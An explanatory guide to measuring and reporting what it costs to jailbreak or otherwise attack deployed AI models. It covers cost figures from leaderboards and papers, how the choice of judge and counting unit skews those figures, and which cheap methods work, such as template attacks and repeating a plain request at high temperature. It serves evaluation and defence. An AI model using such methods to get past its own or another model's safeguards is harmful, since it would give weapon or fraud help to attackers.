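# How to estimate and report the cost of attacking a deployed AI model

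## What an attack cost estimate is and what it can tell a reader

An attack cost estimate states what an attacker must spend, in money, queries, computing or hours of expert time, to make a particular AI model fail in a particular way. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI models, published such estimates for four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past a model's safeguards, at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost for each above $14,000.

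The $58 figure is what FAR.AI spent on a random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks the search found. It is not the full price of breaking the model, and it leaves out the cost of building FAR.AI's testing toolkit. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the test requests in any one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber).

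A summary can easily leave out that last detail. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested", but the technical report has no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology. A reader who had only the announcement would overestimate what $58 buys.

### The basic terms

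The target of an attack is a specific version of a model with its safeguards and settings, plus the request, record or secret key at issue. Settings can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. When Cisco's threat intelligence team tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 88% of the time. Turning reasoning on lowered that rate by more than 40 percentage points, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). A cost estimate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" that omits the reasoning setting therefore leaves the target undefined.

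The threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, access, skill and budget. The attacker in FAR.AI's $58 estimate can send requests through the model's ordinary paid interface, has FAR.AI's toolkit, and needs no particular skill, because the toolkit combines known techniques at random. Skill alone makes a large difference. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 (about 6%) were universal against Grok 4.5. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, put together 500 combinations by hand, and 385 of those (77%) were universal.

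A judge is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. FAR.AI used three automated evaluators and counted a success only when all three agreed. Timm and colleagues checked this rule against human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. Missed successes make a model look more expensive to break than it is.

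The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful under a stated rule. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 20 harmful goals and succeeds once on each. The success rate is then 10% of attempts but 100% of goals.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain, and "most" needs a number, such as FAR.AI's 75%. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, and contrasts it with a model saying something toxic once. The difference matters because many harmful projects take a long series of questions, so one lucky answer doesn't help an attacker much.

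Because an attacker can reuse a technique, its cost has two parts. Development cost is the cost of creating the attack, and marginal cost is the cost of each further use. For a universal jailbreak, the marginal cost may be little more than the price of a query, at least until the developer patches the vulnerability. FAR.AI's $58 figure is a development cost that excludes the toolkit.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, makes nearly the same distinction in a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scheme scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from zero to three. Separate scores are sensible because an attack that took an expert weeks to find may take a stranger a minute to copy, and the expert's effort is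 then a poor guide to how much time or money the stranger needs.

People state costs for several kinds of attack:

- Jailbreaks, which Anthropic describes as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards".
- Prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email.
- Copying a model, in which the attacker uses a model's answers to build an imitation or to recover some of its internal parameters.
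- Extracting training data, in which the attacker gets the model to reproduce records from the material that its developer trained it on.
- Removing or forging a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that a developer adds to a model's output with a secret key. The attacker strips the mark from real output or plants it on text that the model never produced.

### Work factor

An attack cost estimate approximates what security engineers have long called a system's work factor, the effort an adversary must expend to breach it. Almost any system can be breached eventually, so engineers use the work factor to judge whether a breach is feasible for the people who might want to attempt one.

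Tests of language models have mostly reported the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of queries, which leaves out how much effort each success took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks two models to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten queries, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, even though the second took ten times as many queries.

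Their measurements show the same effect within a single model. They ran three attack methods against the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, before its developers had trained it to follow instructions or refuse, and counted the arithmetic operations each attack used. All three methods reached a 100% success rate within ten steps. But to succeed on half of the test requests, the most efficient method needed about 9 trillion operations per request and the least efficient about 59 trillion. The lower figure is the one that matters for the model's security, because an attacker can choose the most efficient method.

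Success rates can hide changes in attacker effort for frontier systems as well as for small open models. Davies reports that testers found a way past the safeguards of every frontier system they examined, but the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A table of success rates would show 100% at both dates, despite the 42-fold increase in attacker effort.

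A reader can only partly recover the cost of an attack from how success rates change as the attacker gets more chances. Cisco compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Help Net Security reports that the success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% with multi-turn attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, and from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4. However, all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single prompts. Giving the same attacker more chances cannot lower the rate at which he eventually succeeds, so the two tests must have used attacks that differ in kind as well as in length. Their results therefore can't be treated as two points on one cost curve.

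It helps if the tester at least states the attack budget, as Gray Swan, an AI security company, does in its prompt injection tracker. Among the models named in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate of compromise within 15 attacks ranges from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The reader then knows how hard the attacker tried, but not whether Nemotron was usually compromised on the first attack or the fifteenth.

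A cost estimate helps a reader judge whether an attack is worth making. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim for a cost high enough to deter realistic attackers rather than for perfect robustness. The aggregator gentic.news, describing a benchmark for AI agents, says that a cost of $10.21 might deter a thief who wants $5 worth of data, while at $0.52 nearly any attack would be profitable.

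This reasoning suits theft and fraud, but it is much weaker for the harms that FAR.AI tested. A group that wants a chemical weapon is not weighing $14,000 against expected revenue, and it may well be able to afford that amount. It can also switch models. If Grok 4.5 would serve its purpose as well as Claude Fable 5, the relevant cost is the $58 to attack Grok, however well Anthropic has defended Claude.

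### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Readers want to know C, the lowest cost at which any attacker within the threat model could reach the goal. If someone reaches the goal after spending c, then C is at most c. One working attack is enough to establish this upper bound, and no later result can invalidate it as long as the target stays the same.

Suppose a team of testers spends an amount B and fails. They have learned that the methods they tried, as they used them, did not work within B. C may still be less than B, because a method they never considered might work for a tenth of the money.

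The point can be put formally. C is a minimum over all attacks that the threat model allows, and any test covers only some of them:

C = min(cost of every allowed attack) ≤ min(cost of every tested attack)

The cheapest attack in a test gives an upper bound on C, because the minimum over some attacks can't be lower than the minimum over all of them. It doesn't give a lower bound, however large the test.

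The cost c is an upper bound only if the judge was right that the attack succeeded and c includes everything the attacker spent, including failed attempts and tools. Timm and colleagues write that for attackers without their tooling, the dollar figures give a relative comparison of difficulty, not an absolute price. The $58 is therefore not an upper bound for someone who must first build the toolkit.

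The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on what an attacker who follows FAR.AI's search would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if there is one to find. It does not cover attackers who search differently. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them across so many combinations would have cost too much. FAR.AI reports that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, so the test omitted the attacks most likely to matter for the two models that withstood it.

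FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), states that the failed search "puts the cost of finding one above $14,200 and rising". The announcement limits this estimate to someone searching "in this way" and adds that the result does not certify safety. Without those qualifications, the figure would be a minimum for every possible attacker, which no amount of testing could establish. FAR.AI's chief executive does not seem to think the problem is solved either. Five days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the safeguards of frontier models "are not robust" and that researchers consistently find ways around them.

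Tests in which attacks failed have misled people before. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe 2025 work by Nasr and others on 12 defences whose designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr's team used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The original tests may have contained no errors, but they measured what weaker attacks could do.

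A test that finds no successful attack still rules out the attacks the testers tried, and the more varied and skilled the testers were, the less likely it is that they missed a cheap one. It also helps readers compare models. The same testers, using the same toolkit, found 63 ways into Grok 4.5 and none into Claude Fable 5, and that difference is real whatever the true minimum cost of attacking Claude may be.

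The same limit applies in cryptography, which has the most developed tradition of stating attack costs. Cryptographers give a cipher's strength in bits, where n bits means that an attacker needs about 2^n operations to break it. For AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, the figure of 2^128 is the number of operations needed to try every key. This is an upper bound, because nobody has proved that a much faster attack is impossible. The security of RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so cryptographers calculate its strength from the fastest known factoring method, and a better method would lower it. Triple DES, an older cipher, has a 168-bit key, but its strength is 112 bits because a known attack takes only about 2^112 operations.

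A few cryptographic schemes have a proven minimum attack cost, because an intercepted message does not contain enough information to reveal the secret, however much computing power the attacker has. Most security proofs in cryptography show only that breaking a scheme would be about as hard as solving some mathematical problem, which is itself assumed to be hard.

The best known attack is better evidence of how hard a system is to attack in cryptography than it is for AI models. AES has been a public standard since 2001, and specialists have been attacking the same design ever since. By contrast, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a single week of July 2026.

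## Defining the target, the goal and what counts as success

An AI model's name does not identify the target of an attack as precisely as a cipher's name, such as AES, because the developer can change the model, its filters or its default settings at any time. A tester should therefore write down eight things before the first attempt. The entries below describe an invented test.

| What to fix | Example entry (invented) |
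|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | Model X, version 2.1, 3–7 August 2026 |
| Safeguards | The developer's input and output filters switched on |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | The developer's default |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, reasoning on, at most 2,000 tokens per answer |
| Access | Paid programming interface, no access to the model's internal parameters |
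| Goals | 40 requests for help with phishing, listed in an appendix |
| Success rule | Two reviewers agree that the answer is usable as written |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first success on a request, or after 200 answers |

Attack results can differ even between neighbouring versions of a model. Timm and colleagues ran their attacks on both Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. In biology, 10 of the combinations their expert put together were universal against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

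Safeguards need their own entry because developers often screen requests and answers with separate programs, called classifiers, and may do so for only some of their models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, and Anthropic had protected three of them with classifiers. A test with the classifiers off gives little information about the cost of attacking the service that customers use.

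Access includes which inputs the attacker can control, as well as whether they can see the model's parameters. FAR.AI's attacker could write the system prompt and fill in earlier turns of the conversation, which someone typing into a consumer chat app usually can't do.

The choice of goals can affect the estimate as much as the choice of model. In his talk, Davies put the time needed to jailbreak a model at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. If a test mixes the two, the average time depends heavily on how many requests of each kind it includes.

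The stopping rule can determine which attack looks best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open models. Against one model, an attack that could collect up to 25 answers per request beat an attack that collected only one, by 64% to 32%. When both could collect up to five answers, the first attack fell 50 percentage points behind the second. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

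### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply ideas from statistics and the social sciences to these choices. A tester sends some requests to a model and counts successes, but readers want to know about requests and answers beyond the ones in the test. The measured success rate is therefore an estimate of a quantity in a larger population. Three things define that quantity:

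- s, the criteria that make an answer a success.
- D, a distribution over goals, meaning the kinds of harmful request that matter and how much weight each kind gets.
- C, the conditions on the attacker, such as access, information and resources.

In the simplest case, the quantity is the probability that one answer meets the criteria:

α = Pr[s(answer, request) = 1], with the request drawn from D and the answer obtained under C

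The tester never observes s or D directly, so they use a judge in place of s and a finite list of requests in place of D. The same scheme works for costs if the tester replaces the probability with, for example, the average number of queries an attacker needs before an answer meets s.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities behind the two numbers must be worth comparing. They introduce the requirements with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients who received a new treatment survived for three years, against 40% of those who received the standard one. That comparison is sensible, but nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, however many patients took part.

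Measurement validity is the requirement that each number measure what it is supposed to. A clinical trial would fail this requirement if the hospital's records listed some dead patients as alive.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known 2023 jailbreak study by Huang and others compared two methods that had different numbers of tries. Huang's team reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Their method drew 392 answers to each request and counted the request as broken if the answer that a scoring program ranked highest was a success. The older method got one answer per request. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once.

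The 31% is a one-shot success rate, the share of requests on which a single answer succeeds. The 89% is close to a best-of-many rate, the share on which at least one of several answers succeeds. Both are correct, but the difference between them doesn't show which attack method is better.

Definitions of success rate also differ in whether the attacker must use the same technique for every request. Suppose one technique works on half of the requests and another works on the other half. An attacker who may choose a technique for each request succeeds on 100% of them, but each technique alone succeeds on only 50%, well below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

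### One answer against the best of 49

To find out how much of Huang's result came from the extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment. They took the same 100 harmful requests and 49 combinations of sampling settings, and drew 49 answers to every request under every combination, or about 240,000 answers per model. They also added two higher temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word.

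On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Most of the gain came from combining random settings with many tries, whereas Huang's team had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. The pattern was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, whose one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

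The average success rate can stay flat while the best-of-49 rate rises, because temperature changes how success is spread over the requests. At low temperatures, many requests had practically no chance of succeeding. At higher temperatures, the chances fell for many requests, but more of those that had practically no chance gained a small one, which is enough when the attacker can try 49 times.

In an invented example with ten requests, raising the temperature leaves the one-shot rate at 20% but increases the best-of-49 rate from 20% to about 97%. At the low temperature, two requests always succeed and eight never do. At the high temperature, the ten requests' chances of success per attempt are 60%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%.

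An attacker who pays per query can now afford the eight requests that were previously hopeless. A cost estimate should therefore state the temperature and whether the attacker can choose it.

Repeating an undisguised request can succeed about as often as a much more elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study by Chu and others and sent them undisguised to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu's team had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request. The best method reached 88% on this model, while most stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Anyone who publishes the cost of a sophisticated jailbreak should also publish the cost of repeating the plain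 request, since an attacker would choose whichever is cheaper.

The 83% has its own problem, which Chouldechova and colleagues point out elsewhere in their paper. Many of the 160 "harmful" requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. A list like this understates the cost of attacking the model because the attacker gets credit for answers that the developer never meant to prevent.

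### How the judge changes the cost

Each extra answer is also another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 50 undisguised requests 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. The model failed on all 50 requests under a rule that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, but on 25 when a language model scored the answers for how specific and convincing they were. Some of the 100 answers were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request.

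Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such mistakes on a one-shot success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Then, on average:

measured success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If every attempt costs the same, the cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A judge that misses successes therefore raises the measured cost per success, and one that counts failures as successes lowers it.

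When the target is hard to break, counting failures as successes is a more serious error than missing successes. Suppose an attack costs $1 per attempt and truly succeeds 1% of the time, so that a success costs $100. If the judge misses half the successes but makes no other errors, the estimated cost is $200. If it catches every success but also accepts 5.8% of failures, the estimate is about $15. With that second judge, the estimate would be about $17 even for a target that nobody can break, because all the "successes" would be mistakes.

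The 5.8% false positive rate is realistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used automated judges with human labels, and 5.8% was the lowest rate any of them achieved on a set of 400 answers. On a second set, of 330 answers without outright refusals, the lowest rate was 3.9%. In that second set, more than a third of the answers that the least precise judge labelled as successes were failures according to the human labels.

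Testers can correct false successes with little work by having a person read every answer the judge flags, because a hard target produces few flagged answers. They should do this during the test as well as after it, since a false success may end the search on a request before the attack has worked. Missed successes are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of answers the judge rejected. FAR.AI's rule that three evaluators must agree reduces false successes but increases missed ones.

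A judge that misses successes can also badly distort the cost estimate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labelled answers. One was a classifier trained for the task. It caught 97.4% of the real successes, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were real successes. It therefore flagged about 17% more successes than there were, so a cost per success based on its verdicts would be about 14% too low. The other three judges were small general-purpose models. The worst caught only 5.9% of the successes, which would make the same attack look about 15 times as expensive as it was. Gao did not tune the instructions for these models, so better wording might have improved their results.

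A single judge can also skew a comparison between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts too many failed attacks as successes on one model and misses too many successes on the other. They also cite a real case from Andriushchenko and others, in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

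*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges become less reliable when the attack, the model or the data changes. A tester who wants to compare costs should therefore check the judge against human labels separately for each model and each attack.

Two judges can disagree without either being wrong if they define success differently. When human reviewers marked an answer as partly successful, Mu counted it as a success. Someone who needs a complete set of instructions would count it as a failure and arrive at a higher cost. If testers keep every answer, readers can apply their own definition of success later. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that correcting a comparison afterwards is often infeasible without such detailed records.

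### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

An answer may be detailed, convincing and wrong. Few testers can check instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics and biology questions, got past the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

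jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, was measured only on questions the model answered, so that refusals would not affect it. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while one cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, and the tax was about as high for a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion.

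Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. With the strongest attack they tested, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

This differs from what Nikolić and colleagues found about model size, but the two studies used different models and mostly different attacks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten phrasings of each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

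The tax matters to a cost estimate if success means getting a correct answer. An attacker who loses 92% of the model's accuracy needs about 12 times as many answers to get each correct one. A 33.1% loss means 1.5 times as many, and a 7.7% loss means 1.08 times. These multiples understate the difficulty for an attacker who can't tell which answers are correct and therefore can't keep asking until he gets one.

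Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a large jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for questions of fact, but their questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and most real projects are longer. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost an average of 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks. A tester who cares about such projects would have to measure the loss on similar tasks instead of using a figure from multiple-choice questions.

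### One attack described twice

One of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested relies on translation. It collected four answers to each of 50 requests from each of three models, which makes 600 answers for 150 pairs of request and model. Both of the following descriptions are correct, and both count all 600 answers as the attacker's spending:

- The attack costs about 4 answers per success, if a success is an answer that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. By this rule it succeeded on 144 of the 150 pairs.
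- The attack costs 150 answers per success, if a success is an answer that a language model scores above 0.5 for being specific and convincing. By this rule it succeeded on 4 of the 150 pairs.

Both descriptions cover the same models, requests and answers, but the cost differs by a factor of 36. The researchers read the 50 final answers that a scoring program had picked from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

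## Counting what the attacker spends

The translation attack described above took 4 or 150 answers per success, depending on what counted as a success. Both figures count answers, but attackers also use tokens, computing operations, dollars, elapsed time and hours of expert work. The choice of unit can change which of two attacks appears to take fewer resources and which of two models looks harder to break.

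### Queries and tokens

A query is one request to the target. Queries are easy to count, and the count doesn't depend on the tester's hardware or the provider's prices. But some attacks do a lot of computing between queries, which the count leaves out.

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that improve a prompt step by step, and compared the computing used by each step with that used to draw an answer from the model. One step of GCG, a common method that requires access to the model's parameters, took 92 times as much computing as drawing one more 256-token answer. For PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, the multiple was 35, and the highest multiple among the five methods was 392. In its standard form, GCG takes hundreds of steps and then draws a single answer, and that answer accounts for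 less than 0.01% of the computing.

A query count can therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order. Beyer and colleagues found that an attacker could match the usual results with up to 100 times less computing by taking fewer steps and drawing 100 to 200 answers at the end. Someone who counted only answers would record 100 to 200 times as many for this attack as for the usual one, even though it takes less computing. The tests covered four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the multiples may differ for frontier models.

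Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Providers usually charge by the token, so a token count reflects the attacker's bill better than a query count does. It also includes the extra text a model writes when it reasons before answering.

The difference between queries and tokens is especially large for long conversations, because the model normally processes the whole conversation so far at each turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a ten-turn conversation contains 5,000 tokens, but the model processes 27,500 in total unless the provider stores earlier results.

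A token from a small model the attacker runs at home costs far less than one from a frontier model, so a total that adds the two together is a poor measure of what the attacker spent.

### Failed attempts, helper models and judges

Published records often contain only the attempts that worked. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) reran a published multi-turn attack on ten models, with 100 harmful requests for each. The attack pursues several conversations per request and abandons the unpromising ones. A helper model writes the attacker's messages, and a judge scores each answer.

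All 100 requests succeeded against Mistral Large 3. Young published the full count of 893 calls, of which 115 went to the target, 663 to the helper model and 115 to the judge. The stored conversations alone would suggest one query per success, because they contain only 200 messages, one from the attacker and one from the target for each request.

The omission matters even more when comparing models. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, resisted the attack better than Mistral Large 3, but how much more it cost to attack depends on the count:

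| What is counted | Mistral Large 3 | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored messages | 200 | 1,968 | 10 |
| All calls | 893 | 24,456 | 27 |
| Calls to the target | 115 | 8,038 | 70 |

The stored messages understate the difference because the attack abandoned many more conversations against GPT-OSS 20B. Counting all calls also narrows the gap, because the helper model does some work however hard the target is. Across the ten models, the helper made between 246 and 548 more calls than the target received. These extra calls make up most of the total against an easy target but only a tiny part of it against a hard one.

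Which of the two larger counts to use depends on the purpose. The number of calls to the target matters if the attacker is worried about detection, while the full list of calls, each at its own price, matters if the attacker is worried about the total cost.

The judge belongs in the attacker's costs if the attack relies on its scores. In Young's study, the scores determined which conversations to continue and when to stop, so an attacker would need his own judge or the time to read the answers. If a tester runs a judge only after the attack, to compile statistics, an attacker would not pay for it.

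Young estimates that the whole study cost about $2,400 in model use over 14 days. The estimate excludes the time he spent adapting and running the attack, and the work of the earlier researchers who devised it and released their code. FAR.AI's $58 figure for Grok 4.5 similarly excludes the cost of developing its toolkit. A tester may spread such development costs over many targets, but should then state how many.

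### Computing operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring attacks in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs when it runs a model. This puts the target, the helper model, the judge and any prompt optimisation on one scale. They use a standard approximation for a forward pass, in which a model processes or generates text:

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

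A forward pass takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model that writes 250 tokens therefore performs about 4 trillion operations. Some attacks also need a backward pass, which calculates how changes to the input would affect the output and takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass.

The researchers applied this accounting to three attacks. Each step of JailBroken, which puts the request into ready-made templates, requires one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge. Each step of PAIR also requires a rewrite by the helper model. Instead of the rewrite, GCG requires the equivalent of about 131 additional passes through the target.

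Each attack had at most ten steps per request and stopped at its first success. For each limit on the number of steps, the researchers calculated two numbers:

- Risk, the share of trials that had succeeded within that limit.
- Computing, the average number of operations per trial up to that point, including the trials that failed.

They plot risk against computing to get a risk-compute curve, then read off the compute to 50% risk, which is the average computing spent by the time half of the trials have succeeded. If the attack never reaches 50% within ten steps, they record the figure as infinite. They measured the curve only at limits of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, so the reported figure can be somewhat higher than the true value.

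They ran the attacks on ten open models with up to eight billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests from one benchmark, HarmBench, and 100 from another, JailbreakBench. They repeated each test with ten random seeds. The two benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. These are some of the HarmBench results, in trillions of operations to reach 50% risk:

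| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
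| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

JailBroken was the cheapest attack on every model in the table. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The later training stages made it cheaper to attack and raised JailBroken's success rate from 50% of requests after fine-tuning to 67% after preference training and 90% at the end.

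Operation counts are more informative for the safety-trained version of Qwen3 4B. JailBroken succeeded about equally often with and without the extra training (83% and 86%), but it took slightly more operations with it. The training made the model easier to attack with GCG, which had never reached 50% success before but now did so with 189 trillion operations. The number of operations also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at the two extremes, so a single average for this model would hide this difference.

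Compute to 50% risk can't be used to compare two attacks that both fall short of 50%. For those cases the researchers use average efficiency, which they define as the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the largest amount of compute on the curve. On the fine-tuned Tulu 3, neither PAIR nor GCG reached 50%, but PAIR was seven times as efficient. The published formula gives an average risk, but the results are in risk per trillion operations, so the calculation must divide by compute a second time. Anyone who wants to reproduce the figures should check the released code.

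### What model size does to the count

The comparison of Qwen2.5 models is the clearest case for counting operations. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk 20-fold under GCG but only 2.8-fold under JailBroken. The success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73% under GCG and from 99% to 94% under JailBroken. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that scaling a model up gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of compute but leaves it nearly as vulnerable to those that need little.

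However, part of this contrast comes from the accounting. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as many operations. Most of the 20-fold increase under GCG would have occurred even if the larger model had been no harder to break.

JailBroken shows a smaller increase because, when the target is the small model, most of the computing goes to the judge, which has eight billion parameters regardless of the target. By the 2NL formula, a 250-token answer from the 0.5-billion-parameter model takes about 0.25 trillion operations, so the judge must account for nearly all of the reported 8.2 trillion. If the attacker judged the answers himself, the computing for JailBroken would also rise by roughly 15 times or more, provided the larger model needed at least as many attempts and wrote answers of similar length.

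Beyer and colleagues avoid the first problem by dividing operations by the number of parameters when they compare models of different sizes. Solving the second requires separate figures for the target, the helper and the judge, which would also make errors easier to find. For example, Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, but processing one input of that length would take at least 29 trillion operations, more than several of the totals they report.

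Their practical point about low-compute attacks still holds after these corrections. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, GCG needed about 18 times as much computing as JailBroken, and an attacker can use JailBroken instead.

GCG also requires access to the target's parameters, which someone attacking a closed model doesn't have. The researchers therefore tested whether prompts developed on one open model would work on another, Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed one. The prompts succeeded on 15% of requests, and the curve levelled off well below 50%, so more computing of the same kind would probably not have helped. The researchers identify the source of the prompts as a Tulu 3 model with eight billion parameters in the methods section, but as Qwen2.5 0.5B in the results. Each pass through the larger model takes about 16 times as much computing, so it is unclear how much this approach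 saves.

Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Counting operations leaves out practical constraints such as memory speed, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel. The automated judge makes mistakes, and some answers may have been cut short. They counted all successes equally, however harmful or useful the answer was. They did not test adaptive attacks, closed frontier models or larger budgets.

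### A single score for success and effort

Operations on the attacker's own hardware are invisible to the company that runs the target. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore count calls to the target instead, because each call is another chance for the company to notice the attack. Their score combines this count with the success rate. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores:

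1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the maximum allowed. A success on the first call scores 1, and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. The cost-aware success rate is the average score over all requests.

A single score can't show whether an attack is quick or reliable. Suppose one attack succeeds on 80% of requests, always on the first call, and another succeeds on every request but always uses the whole budget. Both score 80%, but a thief who expects the company to block him after a few calls would want the first, while one with plenty of time would want the second.

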